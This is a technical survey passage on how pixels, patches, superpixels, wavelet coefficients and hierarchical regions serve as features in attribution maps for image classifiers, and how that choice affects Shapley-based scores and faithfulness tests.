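# Pixels as features in image-classifier attribution, and what sampling pixels does to explanation tests

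## Image classifiers, attribution maps and the question of faithfulness

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input, called a feature, mattered to that output. For an image classifier, a model that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, the scores usually appear as a heatmap over the picture. A developer might use the heatmap to check whether the label "car" depended on the body of the car or on the motorway behind it. Most published work uses single pixels as features, although patches, larger regions and other units are possible. A heatmap can look convincing and still be wrong about the classifier, so researchers have devised tests for heatmaps. Anyone who runs such a test must also decide how to divide the image into parts.

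### Images and class scores

A classifier receives a colour image as an array of numbers with a height, a width and a depth of three, one layer each for red, green and blue. A pixel is one location together with its three numbers, which are called colour values. Images in CIFAR-10, a common research set with ten classes, measure 32 by 32 by 3, which makes 1,024 pixels and 3,072 colour values. Photographs from ImageNet, whose most widely used version has 1,000 classes, usually enter the classifier at 224 by 224 by 3, which makes 50,176 pixels and 150,528 colour values.

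The classifier is a function that takes this array and returns one number per class. These raw numbers, which can take any real value, are the logits. Many classifiers then apply a softmax, which exponentiates every logit and divides each result by their sum, giving probabilities that add up to one. Either the logit or the probability can serve as the class score, but a large change in logits can barely change the probabilities. With two classes, for example, when the gap between the logits falls from 10 to 5, the winning probability falls only from about 0.99995 to 0.993. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) treats the logit as the output, while *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter et al., 2026) records the probability of the target class. One run of the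 classifier on one image is a forward pass, the usual unit for measuring how much computation a test needs.

Gevaert and colleagues define an attribution method as one that takes a model, an image and a class, and returns one number for each of the model's inputs. These numbers form the attribution map, which is specific to that image and class. For example, a classifier gave a well-known photograph in this literature probabilities of 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador", and each label has its own map.

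### How the main methods produce a map

The oldest approach uses gradients. It scores each colour value by the derivative of the class score with respect to that value, which is the rate at which the class score would change if the value changed very slightly. Estimating the derivatives by changing one input at a time takes a forward pass for each input, plus one for the intact image. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) explains that a single forward and a single backward pass give all the derivatives at once. However, the effect of a very small change may reveal little about the effect of a large one. Where the function is locally flat, a feature can have a gradient near zero even though removing it completely would change the class score considerably.

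Integrated gradients, a 2017 method, is meant to repair this by starting from a baseline image that is supposed to contain no information, often a black one. It averages each pixel's gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real image, then multiplies that average by the difference between the pixel's real and baseline values. The resulting scores add up to the difference between the two images' class scores, a property called completeness.

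Grad-CAM uses a late convolutional layer, where the network represents the image as a stack of coarse grids, often 7 by 7 cells each. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to its cells, adds the weighted grids, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Neighbouring pixels therefore get nearly the same score, even if they affect the classifier differently.

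Another large family takes features away and watches the class score. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, fit 26 methods into this description and separate them by how they remove features, which behaviour of the model they observe, and how they condense many removals into one number per feature. Three of them recur throughout the literature on images:

- LIME divides the image into superpixels (connected groups of similar pixels), greys out random selections of them, and fits a simple linear model to the class scores, with more weight on images close to the original. The coefficients are the attribution scores.
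- RISE also removes features at random, each with probability 0.5 in the original experiments. A feature's score is the average class score over the masked images in which it stayed visible.
- KernelSHAP fits a linear model much as LIME does, but with weights chosen so that the coefficients would equal the Shapley values if the regression covered every possible selection.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Applied to images, the players are features and the payoff is the class score. Imagine the features arriving one by one in a random order, and note how much the score changes when feature *i* arrives. The Shapley value of *i* is the average of that change over all orders. For a set *N* of *d* features, with *v(S)* the class score when only the features in *S* are present, it is

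$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in *S* have arrived before *i*. Computing the exact value requires evaluating *v* on all 2^*d* subsets. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit at around 20 features, which gives about a million subsets. For the pixels of an ImageNet input, the number of subsets has more than 15,000 digits, so computing Shapley values for images requires sampling subsets, merging pixels into fewer features, or both.

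### What it means to remove part of an image

A classifier built for a 224 by 224 input cannot run on an image with missing pixels. To remove a feature, attribution methods therefore replace its values with something meant to carry no information. Covert and colleagues list many such substitutes. RISE sets the values to zero, and LIME uses grey. Other methods blur the region, fill it in with a generative model, or, as KernelSHAP does, average the class score over replacement values taken from other data.

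Even a pixel value of zero is ambiguous. It means black in the original image, but engineers commonly subtract the training set's average from an image before it enters the network. Zero then means the average colour, which is close to grey for a varied collection of photographs.

Each substitute has a known defect. A fixed colour can itself be informative. With a black baseline, integrated gradients assigns a score of exactly zero to every black pixel of a black camera, though those pixels very likely contributed to the label "camera". Blur leaves large, smooth objects such as mountains recognisable. A generative model produces more natural pictures but takes much more computation, and the scores then depend on that model as well as the classifier. A more general concern is that a partly erased photograph resembles nothing in the training data, so the classifier's response may reflect the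 strangeness of the picture more than the loss of the feature.

The choice of substitute can change the scores even without any such artefact. Sarpong and Commey take a model that outputs the product of its two inputs, and explain its output at (1, 1). Against the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each input one half, because neither raises the output without the other. Against the baseline (1, 0), the first input gets 0 and the second gets 1. The model and the prediction are the same in both cases, and each set of scores is correct for its baseline. Some evaluators therefore average their results over several substitutes. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports means over black, average-colour and blurred reference images. This makes the results less dependent on one arbitrary choice, but it can hide the fact that a method does well with one reference and badly with another.

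### Why there is no answer key

Nobody has a list of correct attribution scores for a real photograph. A person can outline the dog, but the classifier may have responded to the grass. Akter et al. make this point about brain scans, where closer overlap between a heatmap and the tumour supports a claim about location but does not by itself establish that the classifier relies on the tumour. Inspecting the network does not provide the correct scores either. Its weights and arithmetic contain the full causal account of its output, but Mucsányi and colleagues argue that any much simpler account has to leave something out, and a single number per pixel is much simpler.

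A map's appearance is also a poor guide to its faithfulness. Guided backpropagation produces maps that look much the same after random numbers replace the network's weights. Different methods can disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5, so at least some of the maps must be poor guides to what one hoped to learn from them.

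Artificial images partly solve this problem. FunnyBirds is a collection of computer-generated birds assembled from removable parts. *ConEx* (2026) uses 500 of its images, in 50 classes, to compare attribution scores with the measured importance of the beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The comparison is valuable because removing a part leaves no grey square behind, but it covers only those parts of synthetic birds and does not give a correct score for a pixel in a photograph.

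For ordinary images, evaluators fall back on changing the input and rerunning the classifier, which is always possible. If an attribution map gives certain pixels high scores, removing those pixels should noticeably change the classifier's output. Faithfulness is this agreement between the map and how the output responds to changes in the input, but that definition does not fully specify a test.

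### Three choices inside every faithfulness test

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) breaks such tests into three components. The distribution of comparisons specifies which altered inputs the evaluator compares with the original and how often each one occurs. The assessment rule turns the two class scores from a comparison into a verdict on the explanation. The aggregation rule, usually a mean and sometimes a correlation, combines the verdicts into one number. The paper rewrites eight published criteria in this form. The scheme covers only a fixed model under changed inputs, so it excludes tests that retrain the classifier.

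Reasonable choices of these components can lead to opposite rankings of the same explanations, as Shanklin and colleagues show with a small example. Their model has four features, each present or absent, and a score of 20 when all are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. They evaluate three attribution maps on three criteria. Infidelity is the mean squared gap between each feature's attribution score and the drop when that feature is removed. Sufficiency is the loss in the model's score when only the two highest-ranked features are kept, so a small loss is good. Comprehensiveness is the loss when those two features are removed, so a large loss is good.

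| Attribution scores, features 1–4 | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each map ranks first on one criterion. The map in the top row gives the exact effect of removing each feature alone, but it ranks last on the other two criteria because the features interact. Removing only feature 1 lowers the score by 12 points, yet features 1 and 2 without the others produce a score of only 1. Pixels in a photograph plausibly interact much more than these four features do, so a map that is accurate about single pixels may not do well when an evaluator removes many at once.

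An invented model shows that reversals can happen, but not how often. Evidence from images addresses that question more directly. Gevaert and colleagues compared many criteria on eight datasets and concluded that the criteria seem to measure different underlying properties of attribution maps. Shanklin and colleagues do not regard such disagreement as a malfunction. They argue that the word "faithfulness" leaves the three components unspecified, and that they have to be chosen according to the purpose of the explanation. In their case study of notices to people refused credit, regulations determine part of that choice. Researchers comparing heatmaps for images of dogs rarely have similar guidance.

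The choice of feature affects the distribution of comparisons by determining which altered images can occur, although Shanklin and colleagues do not single out this choice. In *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026), the classifier divides its input into a 14 by 14 grid of patches, and the evaluation masks whole patches. At an input size of 224 by 224, each patch holds 256 pixels, so no comparison in that test can isolate one pixel. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, lists the granularity of the removed units among the design choices that affect these tests, along with the replacement values and the class whose score the evaluator records.

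Sampling pixels belongs to the same component, but the term covers two different procedures. Suppose an evaluator wants to compare a map with the single-pixel effects, meaning the change in the class score when one pixel is removed and all others are kept. For an ImageNet input with one fixed replacement value, this takes 50,177 forward passes, including one for the intact image. If the evaluator instead draws 500 pixels uniformly at random, the intended distribution still weights every pixel equally, and the sample approximates it. Shanklin and colleagues class that kind of approximation as measurement error, which a larger sample can reduce. If the evaluator tests the 500 pixels that the map ranks highest, or removes random groups of 500 at once, the distribution has changed, and running more tests will not recover the average over single pixels.

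## What can count as a feature of an image

Papers about heatmaps use the word "feature" to mean either a scored part of the input or a pattern that a network has learned to detect, such as fur or the rim of a wheel. Learned patterns correspond to activity in the network's inner layers, which is why engineers call the coarse grids behind Grad-CAM "feature maps". A learned pattern recurs across thousands of images, whereas a part of the input belongs to one image. Here "feature" always means a part of the input.

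Mucsányi and colleagues define an input feature broadly, as any aggregation or description of what the model receives. Their list includes single pixels, patches, superpixels and instance masks, which are outlines of individual objects. It also includes attributes of a cat picture such as "furry", "two ears" and "cute". A researcher can remove an ear by greying it out, but no obvious operation removes cuteness from a photograph, so "cute" is hard to test by removal.

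### Switches and a rule

A narrower definition covers everything that removal tests can handle. A feature set for an image *x* consists of *d* on/off switches and a rule *h* that turns every setting of the switches into an image the classifier can run on. With all switches on, the rule must return *x* itself. If *z*(*S*) is the setting in which only the features in *S* are on, and *f* is the class score, then

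$$v(S)=f\bigl(h(z(S))\bigr).$$

The Shapley formula uses this same *v*, and LIME's random greying of superpixels also fits the definition. When the features are groups of pixels, a pixel keeps its own colour if its group's switch is on and otherwise takes a replacement colour.

A feature's score depends on what fills the missing pixels as well as on which pixels are removed. Mucsányi and colleagues compare filling the same missing patch of a cat photograph with grey and with a picture of a dog. Filling it with grey tests whether the classifier needs that part of the image to predict "cat". Filling it with the dog tests whether that part favours "cat" over "dog".

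Mucsányi and colleagues also want the features to partition the image, so that together they cover all of it. Instance masks alone don't meet this requirement because they don't include the road or the sky as features. An evaluator could leave the background visible in every altered image, but the Shapley scores would then add up to the difference between the classifier's score for the full picture and its score for the background alone. No feature would get credit for what the classifier inferred from the background alone. The textbook's solution is panoptic segmentation, which outlines background regions as well as objects.

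Overlapping features cause a different problem. Some methods slide a square window across the image in small steps, so most pixels fall inside several windows. Removing one window at a time is straightforward, but if one window is on and an overlapping one is off, the method needs an additional rule for the pixels they share.

### From colour values to object parts

| Kind of feature | Number in a 224 by 224 image | What "off" does |
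|---|---|---|
| Colour values | 150,528 | Replaces one of the three numbers at one location |
| Pixels | 50,176 | Replaces all three numbers at one location |
| Patches of 16 by 16 pixels | 196 | Replaces a square block |
| Superpixels | Set by the user, often tens or hundreds | Replaces an irregular region of similar colour |
| Objects or object parts | Depends on the picture, usually few | Replaces everything inside an outline |
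| Wavelet coefficients | 150,528 | Sets to zero the contrast at one place, scale and orientation in one colour layer |

Colour values are the finest of these units, and gradient methods score them without extra work. A map of colour values could reveal that a fruit classifier depends on red more than on green or blue. But removing a single colour value can have odd effects. The textbook by Mucsányi and colleagues illustrates gradients with a very pale pink pixel, (232, 216, 231). Setting its red value to zero gives (0, 216, 231), which is bright cyan. This adds a conspicuous dot to the picture and darkens the pixel, so the resulting score mixes the effects of hue and brightness. Readers may need to check which unit an author means, because the same textbook flattens the image for its derivations and calls every colour value a pixel.

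When a whole pixel is one feature, its red, green and blue values change together. This avoids the cyan dot that removing only the red value can leave in a light area. A pixel map can also trace a whisker or a cable that a larger unit would blend into its surroundings. However, it cannot show whether a pixel mattered as part of an eye or as part of a texture, and removing a single pixel often changes the class score very little.

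A grid of patches needs far fewer tests than testing individual pixels, and it is the same for every image of a given size. Its lines don't follow the contents of the picture, so a patch containing half an ear and some sky gets one score for both. Superpixels fix much of this by following visible edges, and the maps are easy to read. But the edges in these maps come from the segmentation algorithm, so a crisp outline around a guitar in a LIME map is evidence that the algorithm found the guitar, not of how precisely the classifier located it.

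Mucsányi and colleagues write that superpixels reduce the number of features without making the explanation less sound, meaning less true to the model. That seems too generous, because a superpixel's score can be correct for the superpixel and still hide that the classifier used only a small mark inside it. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026), a method for explaining image classifiers, starts from the related complaint that LIME fixes its regions before running the classifier and so cannot refine a bad segmentation afterwards.

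Object parts are the easiest units to talk about. A map that scores the beak and the wings needs no interpretation, provided that someone has outlined them by hand or has a segmentation model good enough to do it. Removing a feature is less convincing in ordinary photographs than in computer-generated scenes such as FunnyBirds, because covering a dog with grey leaves its outline visible. A parts map also cannot show that a classifier relies on something nobody outlined, such as a watermark or film grain.

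### Wavelets and the question of what the model saw

All the units so far are places in the picture. Wavelet coefficients differ because several of them describe the same place at different levels of detail. The simplest version, the Haar wavelet, replaces the four numbers in each 2 by 2 block of a colour layer with their average and three differences (left against right, top against bottom, and one diagonal against the other). The averages form a smaller picture, and the procedure repeats on that picture. The first step turns a layer of 50,176 numbers into four 112 by 112 grids, three of differences and one of averages. These grids also hold 50,176 numbers in total, and the inverse transform restores the image exactly.

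To switch off a coefficient, one sets it to zero and inverts the transform. For example, if a two-by-two block has 200 in its left column and 100 in its right, setting the left-right difference to zero makes all four values 150. This removes the small vertical edge but preserves the block's average brightness. At coarser scales, the same operation removes broader contours.

The argument for using these units is that location alone does not show what the classifier responds to. A high score on a fox's ear could reflect a response to the fur or to the ear's outline. Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision*, developed WCAM to separate such cases. It lays a 28 by 28 mask over the wavelet transform, which gives 784 features, and applies each mask equally to the three colour layers. WCAM alters the transform with random masks, then inverts each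 result to get an image for the classifier. A feature's score is its total Sobol index, the share of the variation in the class score that involves this feature, alone or together with others. With *N* base samples, this takes 786*N* forward passes.

In the WCAM paper's fox example, a pixel map highlights the ear and a hind leg, and WCAM shows the scales at which each matters. The ear matters at 1 to 2 pixels, interpreted as fur, and at 2 to 4 pixels, interpreted as the ear's shape. For the leg, only the overall shape matters, at 4 to 8 pixels. WCAM's scores are shares of variation, which have no sign, so the map cannot distinguish evidence for the fox from evidence against it.

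CartoonX (2022) had already moved a mask-based explanation technique from pixels to wavelets. In *One Wave To Explain Them All*, Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025) extended gradient methods to wavelets too. Their method, WAM, differentiates the class score with respect to the wavelet coefficients by passing the gradient back through the inverse transform, so it needs much less computation than WCAM. They argue that pixel maps miss relationships between scales because moving from one pixel to the next is only a shift in space.

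Their best evidence that the extra information is useful comes from comparing networks. Averaged over 1,000 ImageNet explanations, an ordinary ResNet relied more on fine scales than ResNets trained to resist adversarial changes to their inputs. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern by filtering frequencies out of whole images. A map of locations could not have shown this difference, because two networks can rely on the same ear at different scales.

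On 100 ImageNet images, the WCAM study measured the correlation between the total attribution score of a set of features and the drop in predicted probability when those features were set to a baseline value. For a ResNet-50, the full wavelet map scored 0.191 and integrated gradients scored 0.112. When the researchers collapsed the wavelet map across scales into an ordinary map of locations, its score fell to −0.037. They credit the information about scale for the difference. That may be right, but all the correlations are low, and integrated gradients did better on another network, MobileNet. If each map was also tested by removing its own kind of feature, the tests used different altered images, and a higher correlation need not mean a better explanation.

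The claim to show "what" the model saw is also somewhat overstated. A wavelet coefficient has a place, a scale and, unless it is a coarse average, an orientation. "The shape of the ear" is a person's interpretation of these properties. Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of wavelet determines which structures the map can highlight.

### Merging features changes their scores

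The Shapley value of a large feature is not, in general, the sum of the Shapley values of its parts, so the choice of unit affects more than resolution. Suppose a class score is 1 when pixels *a*, *b* and *c* are all present and 0 otherwise. If we add the pixels in random order, the score changes from 0 to 1 when we add the last one. Each pixel is last in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

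Merging *a* and *b* into one feature leaves two features, each of which is added last in half of the orderings, so the merged feature has a Shapley value of 1/2. As separate pixels, *a* and *b* had a combined value of 2/3, although the classifier, the image and the replacement colours are unchanged. The difference can be much larger. If a score requires 100 pixels together, any 99 of them have a combined Shapley value of 0.99 as separate features and 0.5 as a single feature.

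Merging two features, *a* and *b*, doesn't affect Shapley scores in a model where features act alone or in pairs, but it can change them when three or more features interact. Apart from a constant, any function of features that are either on or off is a sum of terms, each of which contributes a fixed amount when all the features in some set are on. The Shapley value divides each term's amount equally among the features in its set. If a set of *k* features includes both *a* and *b*, the two together receive 2/*k* of the amount before merging and 1/(*k* − 1) afterwards. These fractions are equal when *k* is 2 and differ when *k* is larger.

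Whether image classifiers are simple enough for the merging effect to be negligible is an empirical question. In *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games*, Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier (2025) approximated Shapley values with simplified models that allow interactions among at most *k* features. Across several kinds of explanation task, the approximations converged slowly to the exact values when *k* was 1 or 2, and much faster on most datasets when *k* was 3 or 4. The paper concludes that pairwise interactions are not sufficient, but it also cites earlier work finding that high-order interactions barely exist in explanations of single predictions. Neither result concerns the tens of thousands of pixels in a photograph, so the size of the merging effect there remains uncertain.

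### Owen values and hierarchies of regions

The Owen value, also from game theory, takes groups of features into account. A Shapley calculation adds features in any order, while an Owen calculation adds each group as an uninterrupted block, with the order random both between and within groups. If *a* and *b* form a group and *c* is alone, *c* is added last half the time and gets 1/2, while *a* and *b* get 1/4 each. The group's total now matches the score of the merged feature, so the coarse and fine maps agree.

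The drawback of that consistency is that the grouping influences the score of every pixel. Grouping *b* with *c* instead raises the score of *a* from 1/4 to 1/2. Owen values require the analyst to declare a grouping and apply it consistently, but the scores still depend on the choice of unit.

Groups can contain smaller groups, down to single pixels. For a tree in which each region *T* splits into two parts, *T*₁ and *T*₂, Rashid and colleagues give a recursive formula for a pixel *i* in *T*₁, where *Q* is the part of the image already present:

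$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,\,T_1)+\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,\,T_1).$$

The neighbouring region *T*₂ is thus either entirely present or entirely absent in each altered image. When the recursion stops at a region *T*, every pixel in *T* receives an equal share of *v*(*Q* ∪ *T*) − *v*(*Q*).

This saves a huge amount of computation, but not enough to reach single pixels everywhere. Each additional level in a balanced tree multiplies the number of forward passes by four and adds two. Five levels give 32 regions and take 682 passes, while the sixteen levels needed to separate 50,176 pixels would take about 2.9 billion. Software therefore limits the number of passes, typically to between 100 and 1,000 in the ShapBPT experiments, and uses them to split the regions with the largest scores. The finished map has a value for every pixel, but over most of the image those values are computed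 for regions rather than single pixels.

A good tree is then one that reaches the relevant area in few splits. The standard implementation in the SHAP software library halves rectangles along their longer side. ShapBPT builds its tree from the bottom, starting with single pixels and repeatedly merging the two neighbouring regions for which

$$(\text{colour range})^2\times\text{area}\times\sqrt{\text{perimeter}}$$

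is smallest. The assumption is that areas of similar colour and compact shape probably have similar Shapley values. This seems reasonable for a yellow hazard sign and less so for a classifier that responds to a faint mark on a plain wall, since the mark may merge with the wall early on.

One of their experiments isolates the benefit by replacing the classifier with a formula that outputs the fraction of the object's pixels still visible. Pixels don't interact in this model, so every fully expanded tree would give the same correct scores, and any difference between trees must come from running out of budget. The colour-based tree beat the rectangles at every budget, as one would expect when rectangles straddle the object's outline.

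With real networks, the evidence is favourable but more mixed. Rashid and colleagues report that ShapBPT did better on average than rectangles across seven experiments. On photographs classified by a ResNet-50, the rectangles were slightly ahead on the test that adds pixels in order of importance, and behind on the test that removes them. Two of the study's four scores measure overlap with an outline of the object, so a tree that follows visible boundaries can score well whether or not the classifier follows them too. In a small user study, 20 people ranked four maps for each of four images by how much each map helped them understand the prediction. The ShapBPT map came first in 51% of rankings, Grad-CAM in 33%, LIME in 10% and the rectangles in 6%.

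In *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) make a more theoretical case for grouping pixels. One of the properties that define the Shapley value, the dummy axiom, assigns zero to any feature that never changes the output. They argue that in a convolutional network a pixel's neighbours can absorb its influence, so every pixel in a region gets roughly zero even though the region as a whole matters.

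This argument does not work as stated. If no pixel in the region changed the output, whichever other pixels were present, then adding the whole region one pixel at a time would not change it, and the region would not matter. Their example does show that removing one pixel while keeping all its neighbours may not change the output. But the pixel's Shapley value also includes cases where the neighbours are absent, so it can still be nonzero.

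To build its tree, O-Shap starts with regions enclosed by detected edges. It runs the classifier on each region alone, with the rest of the image filled with the mean colour, and merges neighbours whose class scores are similar. The aim is that if the classifier recognises a dog in a small region, it should also recognise one in the larger region containing it. Zhou and colleagues offer a proof that their trees have this property, but they assume that a merged region's score is the average of its parts' scores. Real networks need not behave like that. In the example with *a*, *b* and *c*, each pixel alone scores 0, so the average is 0, but the three together score 1.

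On ImageNet-S50, a set of photographs with object outlines, O-Shap had the best mean overlap with the outlines, at 0.34 against 0.28 for the SHAP baseline. It did worse on agreement with bounding boxes, at 0.47 against 0.61. Both scores measure location, like the overlap scores in the ShapBPT study.

### Criteria for choosing a unit

The experiments above suggest several properties one might want in a unit, and these properties conflict. If units should be meaningful to people, object parts and superpixels are better choices, and the ShapBPT user study supports regions that follow visible boundaries. But its participants judged which maps seemed helpful, and a map can seem helpful because its regions match what the viewer already considers important.

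Whether features depend on the model matters most when comparing classifiers. Pixels and fixed patches are the same for every network with a given input size. Superpixels depend on the image and the segmentation settings but not on the classifier. O-Shap uses the classifier's scores to draw its regions, so two networks can have different features for the same photograph. If their attribution maps disagree, part of the disagreement may come from the difference in regions.

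Clean removal means that switching a feature off removes it and adds nothing else. No unit achieves this fully. Patches leave square edges, and object masks leave silhouettes. Zeroing a fine wavelet coefficient smooths the picture locally, which probably looks more natural, but zeroing many at once still produces images unlike the training data. The effect of a generative fill depends on the size of the unit. It can predict one pixel from its neighbours so accurately that hardly anything is removed, but for a whole object it has to generate new content.

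In practice, the choice of features often depends on how much computation is feasible. Pelegrina and colleagues represented an ImageNet picture by 14 features, which can be present or absent in 2¹⁴, or 16,384, combinations. They could therefore evaluate every combination, compute exact Shapley values, and measure the error of their approximations. This takes about a third as many forward passes as removing each pixel of a 224 by 224 image once. When Rashid and colleagues ran LIME for comparison, they set the number of segments to one fifth of the budget, so 100 passes meant 20 segments and 1,000 meant 200. These choices are sensible for studying algorithms, but they mean that the size of a feature in the resulting map reflects how much the researchers could compute and is not a discovery about the classifier. Better segmentation does not remove this constraint. Rashid and colleagues also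 tried LIME with Segment Anything, a more recent segmentation model, and found it significantly slower than the usual algorithm.

### Whether the model's own inputs are privileged

One could argue that the features of an image are the classifier's inputs. The classifier is a function of 150,528 numbers, and every rule for removing a feature must produce an array of that size. On this view, patches and wavelets are ways of changing many inputs at once. Using the inputs as features also requires no segmentation algorithm or tree, so two laboratories that do this are at least scoring the same things.

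The opposing case is that what counts as "the model's own inputs" depends on where one draws the boundary of the model. Placing an inverse wavelet transform in front of the network creates a classifier that takes wavelet coefficients as inputs and gives the same answers. Classifying a JPEG photograph already involves a similar step, because the file stores compressed frequency coefficients that software decodes into pixels before the classifier runs. Many vision transformers first cut the picture into patches and turn each patch into a single list of numbers, so one could argue that their natural inputs are the patches.

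Treating the colour array as the input is not entirely arbitrary, since engineers train and distribute most classifiers as functions of such arrays. This makes the array a good common reference for comparing attribution methods. But the classifier may not treat the array's entries as separate parts, and scores for them may not answer the user's question. Someone worried about a dead spot on a camera sensor has reason to ask about pixels, but scores for different spatial scales would be more useful for investigating a blurry lens. If features must be the model's literal inputs, they should be individual colour values. A pixel combines three of these, so using it as the unit needs a different justification.

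## The single pixel as the unit: reasons and objections

Pixels became the usual unit largely because early attribution methods return one number for every input value. Researchers have since offered better reasons for scoring single pixels, though each needs qualifying.

### From input values to pixel maps

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed explaining a prediction by the gradient of the class probability at that input, which has one entry per input value. They applied the method to iris flowers described by four measurements, to molecules in drug discovery and to images of handwritten digits. The flower measurements were chosen because they help to tell species apart. For the digits, the method scores every pixel without anyone first having to decide whether a pixel is a sensible unit to score.

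Four years later, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, set out to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on a class score. They began with a linear classifier, where the score is a weighted sum of the inputs and the size of a weight shows how much its input matters. A deep network isn't linear, but very close to a given image it behaves almost like a linear function whose weights are the derivatives of the score with respect to the inputs. They therefore ranked pixels by the size of these derivatives. A colour image has three derivatives at each pixel, one per colour channel, so they kept the largest in absolute value to give each pixel a single value.

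The analogy between a network's derivative and a linear model's weight is limited, because the derivative for a pixel may change when neighbouring pixels change, whereas the weight describes the effect of its input whatever the other inputs are.

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) had already worked with regions, covering portions of an image and recording how the classifier's output changed. But the pixel maps were quicker to compute and had the same resolution as the input.

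Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, made the pixel part of the definition. Their method, LRP, divides up the class score itself. It starts at the output and works backwards, sharing each neuron's score among the neurons that feed into it. In the simplest version, neuron *i* receives from neuron *k* the amount

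$$R_{i\leftarrow k}=R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}},$$

where *a* is a neuron's activation and *w* the weight of a connection. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the scores at the input add up to the class score.

Different sets of pixel scores can add up to the same classifier output. Suppose a linear classifier outputs 2 because one pixel contributes 3 and another contributes −1. One rule scores the pixels 3 and −1, while another divides the total in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution, which gives 1.5 and 0.5. Both sets of scores add up to 2, but only the first shows that the second pixel counted against the class. Bach and colleagues use a general version of this example to show that conservation alone is not enough, and they describe LRP as a set of constraints that several algorithms can satisfy.

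### Doing without segmentation

Bach and colleagues point out that their method involves no segmentation, which spares it the outside algorithm that superpixels depend on.

However, people tend to bring segmentation back when they want to use the map. To locate objects, Simonyan and colleagues took pixels above the 95th percentile of their map as examples of foreground colours and those below the 30th as examples of background. They then ran a colour segmentation algorithm to find the rest of the object, since the map might mark only its most distinctive part. The resulting boxes had an error rate of 46.4% in a 2013 competition, against 29.9% for the winner, which had used location labels in training. Because this segmentation came after the scoring, it could not affect the scores, as it can in LIME, which segments the image first.

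A map can also give every pixel its own score even if no pixel was tested alone. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, divided each image into about 49 segments and removed them with masks that fade out towards the edges. They scored each pixel by averaging the segment scores, weighted by how strongly each segment's mask covered that pixel. On a removal test with three ImageNet networks, these maps did better on average than maps that gave all pixels in a segment the same score. This result supports smoothing between segments, but it is little evidence about pixels as units, since none of the altered images isolated one.

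### How large is a pixel?

Another argument for single pixels is that using larger blocks means guessing the size of the features that matter. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, give this reason for removing pixels one by one when they evaluate attribution maps. Earlier evaluators had used blocks of 9 by 9 pixels, and choosing that size assumes something about the spatial scale of the features in the image and of the information in the map.

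But a pixel also has a size, which depends on the input resolution. One pixel of a 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 image covers about 0.1% of the picture. A 9 by 9 block in a 224 by 224 ImageNet image covers about 0.16%, and Tomsett and colleagues note that the two are similar. A single pixel of the larger image covers only 0.002%. Removing one pixel from a CIFAR-10 image therefore removes the same share of the picture as removing a 7 by 7 block from the ImageNet image, so "single pixel" experiments on these two datasets differ in scale by a factor of 49.

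A 9 by 9 block and a single CIFAR-10 pixel cover similar shares of their pictures, but removing them probably destroys different amounts of information. The block holds 243 colour values and can contain a stripe or the corner of an eye, while the pixel holds three values and shows one flat colour.

Pixel attribution scores can shrink when an image is enlarged, even if the picture and the classifier's decision stay the same. Suppose we double an image's height and width by copying each pixel into a 2 by 2 block, then add a first step to the classifier that averages each block. The new classifier gives exactly the same answer as the old one. But removing one of the four small pixels moves their average only a quarter as far as removing the original pixel would, and the derivative for each small pixel is a quarter of the original pixel's.

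Software usually shrinks photographs before classifying them, so a pixel attribution map describes the shrunken picture rather than the original. If the software reduces a square photograph from 3,000 pixels wide to 224, each input pixel covers the area of about 180 original pixels.

Choosing pixels therefore means choosing the smallest scale the input allows. That can be a good choice, but readers may not notice that a pixel-level test has a scale, whereas an evaluator who removes 9 by 9 blocks has to report the block size.

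### Where the fine detail comes from

Small units can show detail that is lost in larger ones. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses LRP to give every pixel of a tissue image a score for or against a class. A coarse patch in such an image could easily cover several cells and give them all the same score.

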